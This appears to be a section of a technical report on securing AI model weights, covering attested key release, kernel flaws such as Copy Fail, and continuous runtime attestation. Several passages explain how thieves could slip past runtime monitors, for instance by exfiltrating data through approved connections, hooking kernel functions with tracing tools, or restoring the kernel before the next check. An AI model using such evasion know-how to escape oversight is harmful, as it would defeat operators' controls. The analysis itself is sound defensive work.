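A TPM quote has a field for data that the requester supplies, and the TPM signs this field along with the PCR values. The node can fill it with

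H(nonce || public key)

and the broker can calculate the same hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. If the malware substitutes its own public key, the hashes differ. If it passes on the healthy node's public key, the broker's reply is useless to it, because only the healthy node has the private key. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives the same reason for placing a public key in the signed document. When a request includes such a document, AWS returns only ciphertext that the matching private key can open.

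This ties the key to a machine, but not to a particular program on it. Any software with access to the TPM can request a quote over its own public key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem on a Kubernetes cluster, where one node may run several pods (groups of containers). The company wanted to release model weights only to an approved serving program, but the launch measurements left out the containers. Two pods with different containers therefore had the same attestation, and any pod could have fetched another pod's secrets. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload. With that change, a pod with a different image, or with the same image and different arguments, gets the encrypted weights but no key.

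If the node is a virtual machine, the broker also needs to bind each quote to a specific instance. Keylime warns that a malicious hypervisor could clone a virtual machine and its virtual TPM, then mix the two copies' messages so that a verifier attributes one copy's quote to the other. Without that binding, the broker may send the key to the wrong copy.

### What happens after the release

Attested key release protects against several kinds of theft. Someone who steals a disk gets only ciphertext, because the key is either with the broker or sealed to a TPM still in the server. A node with an altered boot chain fails the PCR check. A machine the operator never enrolled gets no key from the broker, even if it runs approved software. Stealing the whole server is more likely to work if the key is sealed locally, because the server will still unlock its own disk. If a broker holds the key, it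 can refuse the stolen server once the operator notices it is missing.

In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, 950 of the 1,000 nodes with boot tampering failed attestation. With key release, those 950 never receive the weights. But the 1,000 nodes that attackers compromised after boot all passed, so the broker had already sent them the key. The broker can't undo this, as a timeline for one of those nodes shows.

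| Time | Event | Effect on this node if the broker refuses requests from then on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The node sends a clean quote | The node never gets the key |
| 1 second | The broker releases the key | None, because the node already has the key |
| 5 minutes | The node finishes decrypting the weights | None until the node needs the key again |
| Day 3 | An attacker takes control of the node | None on the plaintext, or on any copy of the key |

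Disk encryption on Amazon's cloud has the same delay. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, a master key protects a separate data key for each disk. When a customer attaches the disk to a server, AWS decrypts the data key and loads it into dedicated hardware, where it stays while the disk is attached. If the customer then disables the master key, the server can continue to read and write to the disk. The change takes effect only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

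On day 3, the attacker may not need to find the decryption key in memory. The boot PCRs haven't changed, so the attacker can generate a new key pair, obtain another clean quote and request the decryption key from the broker. Deleting the decryption key after loading the weights achieves little if the broker will send it again. A TPM quote includes a count of the chip's resets, which a broker could use to limit each node to one release per boot. The node could also extend a PCR after receiving the key, as Windows does with PCR 11. Either way, a serving program that crashed couldn't load the weights again until the node had fully rebooted.

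Attestation before key release does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program after the key arrives, because that attacker can use the key as the program does. Some descriptions of key release overstate its protection. *EigenAI* (2026) presents an AI inference system that splits a decryption key between several services, each of which sends its share only to an enclave (a TEE that runs a particular program) that passes attestation. The paper describes this as "eliminating the possibility of decryption by compromised nodes", which is right for a node whose measurements reveal the compromise but not for one exploited later. The enclave wipes the key when it finishes, which limits how long the user requests that *EigenAI* protects are exposed. Wiping a weight key helps less, because a serving node has to keep the decrypted weights in memory.

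Losing the key can be as bad as losing the weights. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so an attacker can copy it almost instantly, while copying a two-terabyte model takes about 4.4 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An attacker who has the key needs only the encrypted file, which an operator may have guarded less carefully because it was encrypted.

### Leases, rotation, reboots and keys that stay in hardware

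Operators have several ways to limit the damage after a release. They work on different parts of the timeline.

| Measure | What it shortens or prevents | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease on the key | Shortens the time that a well-behaved node can use the key after the operator withdraws approval | An attacker in control of the node can ignore the expiry |
| Key rotation | Prevents an old key from opening files encrypted later | Older encrypted copies, and weights already in memory |
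| Forced reboot | Shortens an intruder's time on the node and clears its memory | Anything already copied, and the flaw that let the intruder in |
| Key that never leaves the accelerator | Prevents software on the host from copying the key | Misuse of the accelerator, or a flaw inside it |

A lease is permission to use the key for a limited time, after which the node has to attest again. It relies on the node's own software to stop using the key and erase it when the time runs out. If renewal requires only another boot quote, a node that an attacker compromised after boot will still be able to renew. Adding checks on the running system could make renewal harder.

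Key rotation is less useful for weights than for passwords. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but stolen weights still run the same model. Rotation also has to replace the data key, which encrypts the weights. If an operator only re-encrypts the same data key with a new master key, anyone who copied the data key can still open the file.

Reboots can remove an intruder, but often too late. With weekly reboots, an intruder who arrives at a random moment has an average of three and a half days before the next reboot, far more than the 4.4 hours needed to copy the whole model in the example above. Even with a reboot about every nine hours, roughly half of intruders would have enough time. An intruder removed by a reboot may also get back in through the same flaw.

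Keeping the key inside the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, changes more of the timeline. *Tessera* (2026) describes such a design for edge devices, in which the accelerator and the main processor share memory. The manufacturer fuses a private key into each chip, and only a secure enclave on the chip can use it. The model's developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key and sends that key to the device in the form

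B = RSA-OAEP(device public key, model key || H_app)

RSA-OAEP is a standard public-key encryption method, and H_app identifies the application that may use the model. The enclave checks the application's code-signing identity against H_app, then writes the model key directly into the registers of a decryption engine. The weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and the engine decrypts them on their way into the accelerator. A hardware firewall prevents the main processor from reading the accelerator's plaintext memory.

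An attacker who took over the host on day 3 would find neither the key nor the decrypted weights in shared memory. This protects the weights much better than an ordinary server does. But *Tessera* describes a design for edge chips, whereas a large model may need dozens of data-centre GPUs and links between them. The encrypted message B also has no expiry date, so withdrawing permission from a device that already has the message would need another mechanism.

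### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, combines brokered release with leases. It is for cases where a customer wants to run an AI developer's model on servers the customer controls, so the developer has to protect the weights from the owner of the machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE released it as a developer preview with a software kit and a public set of tests.

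The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and sets out the conditions for unlocking them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign the policy. It lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence the broker must require, which can include evidence from the GPU.

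When a serving program requests the weight key, the broker issues a single-use challenge. The program's attestation must cover that challenge, the software measurement and a temporary public key. The broker checks the signatures, certificates, any revocations and the age of the evidence, then encrypts the weight key to the temporary public key. The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest it trusts, because otherwise a customer could write a more lenient policy, sign it with other keys and present it as valid.

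Siddique ran a public demonstration of the release decision. The program first submitted an approved measurement, and the broker released the key. It then submitted a different measurement, representing a modified serving program, and the broker withheld the key because that measurement wasn't on the approved list. Both requests used a fresh challenge and the same manifest.

The demonstration tested very little of the security, though. Pogorelec notes that the broker and the serving program ran in a single ordinary Python process. The attestation evidence was synthetic, made up by software in the right format, and the key was a placeholder. The demonstration loaded no weights and used no protected hardware. The software passed all 91 cases in the test suite, which is good evidence that the broker's logic follows the specification, but these tests also rely on synthetic certificates and skip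 the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

OPAQUE reports that it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. That would show that the protocol works with real evidence, but it wouldn't show that an attacker can't get the weights. The manifest doesn't solve the problem of signing keys extracted from the hardware, which matters more than usual here because the customer has physical access to the machines. Siddique also warns that attestation doesn't remove any function the approved program has for exporting weights.

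Authorisation under the manifest expires unless the serving program renews it at set intervals. If the program misses a renewal, the specification requires it to stop serving and wipe its key. The Agentic AI Foundation article leaves two parts of this to deployers. They need a suitable source of time, since a customer who controls the server's clock might otherwise delay the expiry. They also need to ensure the key is actually wiped, because a Python program that changes its status to "expired" has not necessarily erased anything from memory. Even if the key were wiped, the decrypted weights would stay in GPU memory until the serving program erased them too.

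## Compromise of a running node after the key has been released

An attacker who takes over a node on its third day of service does so long after the broker has released the key. Inferring secure weights from a clean boot requires two premises that rule out such a compromise. P3 (soundness) is that the measured software has no exploitable flaw, and P4 (persistence) is that the node is running only the software it measured. They often fail together, because attackers use a flaw in approved software to run their own, but either can fail alone. A crafted request might make the serving program return parts of its own memory, which violates P3 even though no program has changed since the node measured it. Someone with a stolen administrator password might install a new program, which violates P4 even if the approved software has no flaws.

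### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in the Linux kernel that let any local user take full control of a machine. The security company Theori published it on 29 April 2026. It is a good test of both premises because the affected kernels were genuine, current and in use almost everywhere.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), written for the discoverers, traces the flaw to three kernel changes, each reasonable at the time. In 2011, developers added an encryption routine that used part of its output memory as scratch space. In 2015, they let ordinary programs pass file contents to the kernel's encryption code directly from the page cache. This was still safe, because the code only read the cached pages and wrote its output elsewhere. In 2017, an optimisation made the code use the same memory for input and output. This made the cached pages writable, so the 2011 routine could leave four bytes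 of scratch data in them.

As a result, a user with no special rights could change the cached copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. Linux runs programs from the page cache, so the user could become root, the account that controls the whole system, by changing the cached copy of a program that always runs with administrator rights.

Many earlier kernel flaws could be exploited only on certain versions or with lucky timing, but Im's team used the same 732-byte script to become root on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. The kernel developers' record, reproduced in *CVE-2026-31431* (Schaumann, 2026), lists 4.14 as the first affected version and 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 as the first fixed versions. Version 4.14 came out in 2017, so the flaw went unnoticed for more than eight years.

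Containers did not stop the attack, because all the containers on a node share the host's kernel and page cache. In a follow-up post on 19 May, Im demonstrated a route from a Kubernetes pod to root on the host. Kubernetes' default filter on requests to the kernel did not block it, according to Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026). However, CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that an attacker inside a virtual machine could become root there but could not use this flaw to reach the host.

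The file on disk never changed. When a program modifies a cached page in the normal way, the kernel marks the page so that it will later write the change to disk. Copy Fail bypassed that step. Once the kernel dropped the page or the machine restarted, the next read loaded the clean version from disk. Schneier writes that tools that monitor files for changes don't detect the modification. According to copy.fail, the discoverers' website, these tools would probably detect it while it was still in the page cache, because they read files through that cache. The second account fits better with how the cache works, but a tool can detect the change only if it runs before the modified page is gone.

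Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and the fix entered the main kernel source on 1 April. But most servers run a kernel packaged by a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat. InfoQ (2026) reports that the major distributions began shipping fixes only in the days after 29 April. Anyone who followed the kernel's public source code could therefore have studied the fix for about four weeks before most operators could install it.

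There is some evidence that Copy Fail has been used in real attacks. On 30 April, the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) passed on reports of attacks and counted 91 versions of the exploit in circulation. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May, and CyberInsider reports that federal agencies had until 15 May to fix it. But Microsoft (2026) described the exploitation it had seen as limited and mostly testing. None of these reports mentions stolen model weights.

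### What the boot quote showed

Suppose an operator approved one of the affected kernels and started a node with it on 1 March. For each date, the table shows the result a verifier would have returned after checking the boot measurements in a fresh quote from the node.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Verdict on the node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw privately | Clean |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main kernel source | Clean |
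| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw and a working exploit | Clean |
| 30 April | An attacker becomes root on this node | Clean |
| 1 May | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Clean, unless the operator has withdrawn approval of the kernel |

In the toy example of measured boot, the approved software left the register at 255. The attacker on 30 April changed no measured file and had no reason to extend a boot register, so the register would still have held 255 on 1 May. Im adds in a follow-up that the exploit does not inject code into the running kernel, so even a hash of the kernel's code in memory could have matched the approved version.

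P3 was false on every affected node from boot, whether or not anyone attacked it. P4 became false only on attacked nodes, when the altered program ran. An operator needs evidence from the running system to find those nodes.

An attacker could use Copy Fail only after getting code to run on the machine. Microsoft's examples of ways to do this are remote login access, a malicious software-build job and a compromised container. On a node that runs little besides the serving program, the most likely way in is through that program, and an attacker who controls it can already read the weights. A kernel flaw matters more when the attacker starts in software that has no access to the weights, such as a log collector, a monitoring agent or another customer's container. Operators can reduce the risk from kernel flaws by keeping such software off the nodes that hold weights.

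### What control of the kernel exposes

Root can normally load new code into the kernel, but some systems accept only code that carries an approved signature. This restriction makes little difference to the weights on most nodes, because root can already open the weight file and inspect the serving program. The kernel enforces SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux features that restrict what programs can do. Microsoft notes that both are of little use after an attack like Copy Fail.

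The next table assumes an ordinary node without confidential-computing hardware, on which the attacker has full control of the kernel.

| Place | What the attacker can read | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File in storage | Any weight file that the node can open and decrypt | Files that the node has no permission to fetch |
| Page cache | Plaintext, if the kernel does the decryption | Contents that the kernel has already dropped |
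| Process memory | The serving program's plaintext copy | Copies that the program has erased |
| Transfer buffers | Weights on their way to the GPUs | Little, if the attacker can make the program load again |
| GPU memory | All the weights on this node's GPUs | Weights on other nodes' GPUs |
| Links | Data that this node sends or receives | Traffic between other nodes |
| Checkpoints | Those that the node's credentials can open | Checkpoints in storage with separate credentials |
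| Crash dumps | Dumps on the node, and new ones that the attacker triggers | Dumps that the operator has moved elsewhere |

Disk encryption does not protect the page cache on a running node, because the kernel decrypts each block before caching it. An attacker with root can open the weight file just as the serving program does, without the key. The key is also in the kernel's memory while the disk is unlocked.

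A program can avoid the cache by using direct input and output, in which the kernel moves data straight between the disk and the program's memory. This works only if every program that handles the file does the same. A download tool that wrote the file in the normal way, or a script that checked its hash before loading, may already have left plaintext in the cache. Loaders that map the file into memory use the cache by design, and some file systems fall back to the cache without reporting an error when they cannot carry out a direct request. Direct input and output removes a cached copy that could outlast the serving program by weeks, but the plaintext is still in that program's memory while it runs.

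An attacker with root access can normally read the serving program's memory, using the Linux feature that lets debugging tools read the memory of other programs. An administrator can restrict this feature, but the kernel enforces the restriction, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove it.

GPU memory is on separate chips from main memory, but an attacker on the host can reach it in two ways. The first is through the GPU driver, which runs as part of the kernel and decides which program can use which region of GPU memory. The driver normally keeps programs out of each other's regions, but an attacker who controls it can grant access to any region. The second is through the serving program, which has legitimate access to the weights. An attacker who has taken over that program can copy the weights back to main memory with a standard function in the GPU's programming interface.

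A recent GPU can copy about 50 gigabytes per second to main memory, so copying 80 gigabytes takes less than two seconds. Sending the data out of the building takes far longer, so network limits can still help after a compromise.

Splitting a large model across servers gives it only limited protection. With eight 80-gigabyte GPUs per server, a two-terabyte model needs four servers, and an attacker who controls one can read at most 640 gigabytes from its GPUs, or 32% of the model. But that server may also be able to open the complete weight file in shared storage. The other three servers probably run the same kernel, because an operator who maintains a list of approved measurements has good reason to keep the number of versions small. If so, an exploit that works on one server will work on all four, provided the attacker can get a foothold on each.

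### Altering files and reading weights

Copy Fail let users change the cached copies of files that they could already read, but it revealed nothing by itself. It was a failure of integrity, whereas theft of the weights is a failure of confidentiality. An attacker whose account had permission to read the weight file could have copied it without Copy Fail. The flaw helped attackers who lacked that permission, because they could use it to alter a program so that it made them root, and root could read everything.

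An attacker could also use the flaw to alter the cached copy of the weight file. Many models store each weight in two bytes, so a single four-byte change would replace two weights. Weights already in GPU memory would not change, but a serving program that restarted and loaded the file from the cache would run an altered model, even though the file on disk still matched its published hash. This sabotage would not give anyone a copy of the model. Checking the weight file's hash can reveal sabotage but does not prevent theft, because a thief has no need to change the file.

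### A flaw in the software that connects containers to GPUs

An attacker can gain the same control without a kernel flaw. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which prepares containers to use a server's GPUs, runs with extensive rights on the host. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a container with three malicious lines in its build file gain root on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* attributes the flaw to a subtle misconfiguration in the steps that the toolkit runs as a container starts.

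NVIDIA's advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes, lists information disclosure as one possible result. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* includes proprietary AI models on shared servers among the data at risk. Cloud providers that rent out GPUs run their customers' containers, so any customer could have tried the attack. A company that runs only its own containers was less exposed, because an attacker would first have had to get a malicious container into its systems. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in July 2025, according to the entry in MITRE's catalogue of flaws.

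Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) records that the flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and that version 1.17.8 fixed it. A verifier that checks only the firmware, bootloader and kernel could not tell 1.17.7 from 1.17.8, because the toolkit starts after all three. It could if the measured boot included a hash of the whole file system. But until July 2025, an operator with such a hash would most likely have approved version 1.17.7, because the flaw was not yet public.

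### Whether prompt patching restores P3

An operator could reply that these cases show only the danger of running old software. Once a fix is out, the operator can install it and replace the old kernel's hash with the new one on the approved list. Any node that still boots the old kernel will then fail attestation and will not receive the key from the broker.

The reply has some merit, and attestation identifies patched nodes better than the usual method of checking each machine's version number. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) warns that a distribution may add a fix to an older kernel without visibly changing its version. The fix always changes the kernel's hash, so a verifier can tell which nodes booted the fixed kernel even when the version numbers match.

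Nodes that are already running are harder to fix. A new kernel on the disk has no effect until the node restarts, and restarting interrupts the node's work, which may be a training job that has been running for weeks. Suppose an operator restarts 5% of its 10,000 nodes each day. Restarting them all takes 20 days, and after ten days 5,000 nodes still run the old kernel. If the verifier requests a new quote from those nodes, they will fail the check because their PCRs still contain the old kernel's hash. If it checks nodes only at boot, it will not detect the old kernel. In both cases, the decrypted weights are already in the nodes' memory. Old kernels also become easier to attack over time. In September 2026, researchers published exploits for four Linux flaws that already had fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root*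 (2026).

Operators can fix some flaws without a restart, but boot attestation doesn't show whether they have done so. For example, SUSE issued live patches for Copy Fail that replace the faulty code in a running kernel. Patched and unpatched nodes both still have the old kernel's hash in their boot registers, so the verifier accepts both if the operator keeps that hash on the approved list and rejects both if the operator removes it.

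Similarly, a boot attestation may not show whether a node uses CERT/CC's workarounds for Copy Fail. One workaround is a kernel option that stops the vulnerable component from starting at boot. GRUB records kernel options in PCR 8, so a verifier can confirm that the node used the option. The other is a configuration file that blocks the component from loading, which a verifier can see only if the measured boot covers the file system. After Copy Fail, Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable Linux kernels, proposed a switch for turning off a vulnerable kernel function while the machine runs. In a message that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, Levin wrote that fleets otherwise stay exposed until they restart into a patched kernel. Boot measurements would not show whether a node had used that switch.

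Patching a node also does not protect weights that an attacker has already copied from it. Microsoft advised operators to treat any attacker's code in a container as a possible compromise of the host and to replace affected nodes quickly.

The reply also assumes that a fix exists when attackers learn of the flaw, which was not the case several times in 2026. About a week after Copy Fail, Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that also let users alter the page cache. Someone had broken the agreement to keep them secret, and Kim wrote in a statement quoted under Schneier's post that no distribution had a patch. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) describes Fragnesia, another flaw of the same kind, from May, and Antipov's *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли* (2026) reports one from June.

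In October, a vulnerability-reporting programme made six unpatched Linux flaws public by sending its reports to open mailing lists. One of them was in a part of the kernel that the Dirty Frag fix had missed (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). An exploit for this flaw was public before the kernel developers had merged a fix, and testers used the exploit to become root on current versions of Debian, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux. An operator who had installed every earlier patch was still vulnerable.

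Later that month, on 27 October, Anthropic announced that its AI model had written an exploit for a flaw in the kernel's networking code. The exploit gives root to a remote attacker with no password or prior access to the machine, provided the server accepts multipath TCP connections, which can use several network routes at once. Applications must enable this feature, but programs written in recent versions of Go, a common language for server software, do so by default when they accept connections. Two days after the announcement, neither Ubuntu nor Red Hat had released a fixed kernel, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Vendors' severity scores for the flaw range from 5.9 to 9.8 out of 10.

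To use invented numbers, if six serious kernel flaws become public in a year and each fix takes ten days to take effect on the average node, that node spends 60 days a year, or 16% of the time, running a kernel with a publicly known flaw. Cutting the delay to three days reduces this to 18 days, or 5%. Prompt patching is therefore worth the effort, although neither figure includes flaws that are not yet public.

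Copy Fail was such a flaw for more than eight years, and no approved list could have excluded it. Its discovery also suggests that others will be found quickly. Taeyang Lee of Theori suspected that the route from the page cache into the encryption code might contain flaws, and gave the company's AI tool that hint. The tool found Copy Fail in about an hour. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview by itself wrote exploits that gain root on Linux, and that engineers without security training asked it for remote exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, but an attacker who finds one first can use it on nodes that run the newest approved kernel and pass every boot check.

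## Whether repeated or continuous attestation repairs the argument

If a boot attestation goes out of date, an operator can attest each node more often. The verifier can request the same boot quote every hour or minute, or the node can collect new evidence about the software it is running now. People may call either one continuous attestation, but the two methods have very different effects on P4 (persistence), the premise that the node is running only the software it measured.

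### Requesting the boot quote again

The boot PCRs keep their values until the node restarts, so a verifier that requests a quote every minute receives the same boot values 1,440 times a day, each time with a new nonce and signature. If an attacker takes control of the kernel at noon, the 12:01 quote still passes.

Repeating the quote still has some uses. Each new quote shows that the TPM is present and responding. Its reset count reveals any reboot since the last quote, so the operator can investigate unplanned ones. Repeated quotes also identify nodes still running a kernel the operator has withdrawn.

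A repeated quote contains new evidence about the node's software only if it covers a register that changes after boot. On Linux, PCR 10 changes after boot if the operator has turned on the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the kernel component that hashes files. If an intruder then installs and runs a new program, IMA records a hash that the verifier doesn't recognise. But IMA doesn't re-examine the running kernel, and it is part of that kernel. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that IMA and its extensions therefore inherit the kernel's weaknesses.

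### MITRE's draft framework

In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose that a node keep producing new evidence for as long as it runs. The framework is a public draft from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, co-wrote it. Invary sells runtime integrity checks, so it stands to gain if operators adopt the framework, although the draft endorses no product.

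The framework is for workloads inside TEEs and divides the evidence into layers. The table splits the runtime layer in two, as the draft does.

| Layer | Evidence | Possible verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Signed hardware report, boot measurements, firmware versions, and a separate report from each GPU if the operator requires it | Pass, fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of containers, IMA's log from boot, lists of software components | Pass, fail |
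| Runtime, kernel | Hashes of kernel tables, list of loaded modules, optional deeper checks of kernel memory | Pass, alert, fail |
| Runtime, processes | New processes, outbound connections, patterns of requests to the kernel, files that IMA hashes after boot | Pass, alert, fail |

The platform and image layers mostly repeat what a good boot attestation would include. The runtime layer is new, and the node collects its evidence every 60 seconds by default.

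The kernel checks look for rootkits, malware that hides inside the kernel. When a program requests a kernel service, such as opening a file, the kernel looks up the address of the right function in its system call table. A rootkit can replace an address in the table so that the request runs the attacker's code first. The framework hashes the whole table and compares the result with a hash taken at boot. It does the same for the table that the processor uses to handle interrupts and errors. It also compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list.

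The process checks use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. These programs report each new process and attempted outbound connection, and the framework compares the reports with lists of the workload's expected behavior. The programs also compare each process's requests to the kernel with its usual pattern.

Spina and colleagues rule out hashing the weights at boot because a model file can exceed 100 gigabytes. They rely instead on authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the file when the node decrypts it. Like a file hash, this check can reveal sabotage but not theft.

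A failure in any active layer makes the overall verdict a failure. An alert alone notifies the operator but leaves the node trusted. After a failure, the operator's systems withdraw trust, for instance by revoking access to keys or blocking traffic. Spina and colleagues recommend then replacing the node instead of repairing it. They write that revoking the keys leaves the workload "effectively" inert. But a serving node has already decrypted its weights, so blocking its traffic does more to prevent theft than revoking its keys.

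Checks this frequent need an extremely low rate of false alarms. With one verdict per minute, a fleet of 10,000 nodes produces 14.4 million verdicts a day. If one in a million is a false failure, the operator loses about 14 healthy nodes daily. Operators can start the runtime layer in a learning mode that only raises alerts, but then an intruder who triggers an alert stays on a trusted node until somebody reads the alert.

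### What the runtime checks miss

Spina and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these checks. The table applies those limits to a thief on a node that uses the basic kernel checks and the process checks.

| What the thief does | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Loads an unapproved kernel module | The module list fails |
| Changes the system call table | The table's hash fails |
| Starts an unapproved program | An alert or failure |
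| Connects to an unapproved server | An alert or failure |
| Hooks a kernel function with Linux's own tracing tools | Pass |
| Reads the weights through the serving program's usual operations | Pass |
| Hides the weights in traffic to an approved server | Pass |

Linux's tracing tools, such as kprobes and ftrace, let an administrator attach code to almost any kernel function. An attacker with enough privilege can use them to redirect the kernel without changing its tables or module list. A monitor can find these hooks by listing all active hooks. The draft requires implementations that don't do this to disclose the gap.

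The other two passes are harder to fix. Behavioural monitoring detects departures from a profile, so an attacker who stays within the profile triggers no alert. The monitor also records that a connection exists but doesn't inspect its contents. Spina and colleagues list several ways to smuggle data through a permitted connection, including encoding it in domain-name lookups, ordinary-looking requests or the timing of messages. They suggest also inspecting lookups or message contents. A server that answers users all day sends out a lot of legitimate data, which makes slow theft easier to hide.

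Continuous attestation only partly covers the period when attackers are exploiting a flaw and operators have not yet installed a fix. An exploit that changes no kernel table and starts no new program can pass the runtime checks, and the draft lists attacks that corrupt only a program's data as a remaining risk. Jason Rogers, Invary's chief executive and a co-author of the draft, argues in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (2026) that continuous attestation does cover this period.

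### Where the measuring program runs

The results in the table also depend on accurate measurements. If a monitoring program requests the kernel's list of modules, a rootkit can delete its own entry from the response so that the list matches the approved one. A monitor built on eBPF is no safer, because eBPF programs run inside the kernel that the attacker controls. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) notes that without hardware support, a remote checker could receive the same attestation from an operating system that was faking it.

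The usual remedy is to measure each layer of software from a layer below it. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, explains that deeper components typically have more protection and are harder to corrupt. AMD's SEV-SNP processors allow this inside a confidential virtual machine by offering four privilege levels. Code at the highest level can read the kernel's memory and protect its own memory from a kernel running at a lower level. MITRE's framework allows the appraiser, the component that compares evidence with expected values, to run at that highest level, where taking over the kernel doesn't give an attacker control of the comparison.

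Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, built a system of this kind on a 64-core AMD server. It checks programs and shared libraries as follows:

1. A program asks the kernel to make code from a file executable.
2. A hook in the kernel pauses the request and passes it to a monitor at the highest privilege level.
3. The monitor reads the code from memory, hashes it and looks up the hash in a signed policy.
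4. The monitor logs the result and extends a hash of the log entry into a PCR of a virtual TPM, which also runs at the highest level.
5. The kernel allows or blocks the request according to the monitor's decision.
6. When a verifier sends a nonce, the virtual TPM signs the nonce and the PCR value, and the verifier replays the log against them.

With the policy enforced, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long as normal to start, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. This matters little for a serving program that starts once and runs for weeks.

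Mao and Chang assume that the kernel's hooks pass on every request. An attacker who already controls the kernel could make code executable without calling the hook, leaving the log authentic but incomplete. The system is more useful against an attacker who doesn't yet control the kernel. It would probably have blocked the published Copy Fail exploit, because the monitor hashes the altered program in memory while the kernel is still uncompromised.

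A monitor can avoid relying on hooks by inspecting the kernel's memory directly. Thomas and colleagues use the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, a tool that repeatedly checks the running kernel's control flow and data structures. Their complete attestation system slowed their test application, an email filter between two networks, by only about 1.3%. Three people worked on both this paper and the MITRE draft, so the two are not independent support for the approach.

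The tool relies on the assumption that an attacker needs a lasting change to the kernel to benefit from a flaw. That is reasonable for a spy who wants to stay for months, but a thief may need only a few minutes to copy the weights. Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a game in which the attacker can also repair what they corrupted. A thief who restores the kernel before the next inspection will pass that inspection, even if the monitor runs at the highest privilege level.

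### Getting the verdict to the operator

Under MITRE's framework, the appraiser runs inside or next to the TEE, and a component called the publisher sends signed results to the operator. This keeps private data on the node and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory every minute, but the operator receives the results without the raw evidence.

Spina and colleagues call one resulting risk the "lying publisher" problem, in which a compromised publisher might hide failures, resend old passes or alter evidence. It can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the TEE's signing keys, and a counter on each message exposes an old pass. An operator can also compare what the publisher sent with the appraisal results in a public log that nobody can edit.

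An attacker with full control of a device's software can also stop it from sending reports, as *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) points out. MITRE's framework therefore treats missing reports as a failure. It recommends waiting for twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at the default setting, before doing so.

These defences don't protect against a faulty appraiser. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered-with or misconfigured appraiser could sign false passes with full authority. They recommend including a hash of the appraiser's settings in the image layer.

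### Control-flow and data-flow attestation

The runtime checks described so far mostly identify programs and look for changes to the kernel. But an attacker can take over an approved program without changing its code. In a typical attack, an oversized input overwrites a function's return address, and the program then runs fragments of its own code in an order the attacker chose. The file on disk and the code in memory still match their approved hashes.

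Control-flow attestation aims to detect this by recording the path a program takes through its code. Before deployment, the verifier works out which jumps the program can legitimately make. While the program runs, a trusted component logs the jumps, then signs the log together with the verifier's challenge. The verifier checks the log for jumps that should be impossible. Data-flow attestation adds evidence about the program's data, such as its inputs. This can reveal an attack that makes only legitimate jumps but changes a variable, such as the one that marks a user as an administrator.

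Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) surveyed this research in *SoK* and found that most systems target small embedded devices running simple software, and that support for complex software is still an open problem. Systems for ordinary programs on larger machines either trust the operating system or run the program in an enclave. A single hash of the program's whole path takes little bandwidth to send, but the number of possible paths grows so quickly that the verifier can't work out which one produced it. A full log avoids this but takes up storage and bandwidth. Ammar and colleagues also found that no study had yet concretely shown that a verifier could use such logs to uncover complex attacks and their causes.

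Research from 2026 extends these methods to cloud software and GPUs. *HPCCFA* records control flow in cloud TEEs using counters already built into processors. This works well for short, simple code sequences but has a low detection rate for long, complex ones, so the paper proposes splitting programs into short sections with more measurement points.

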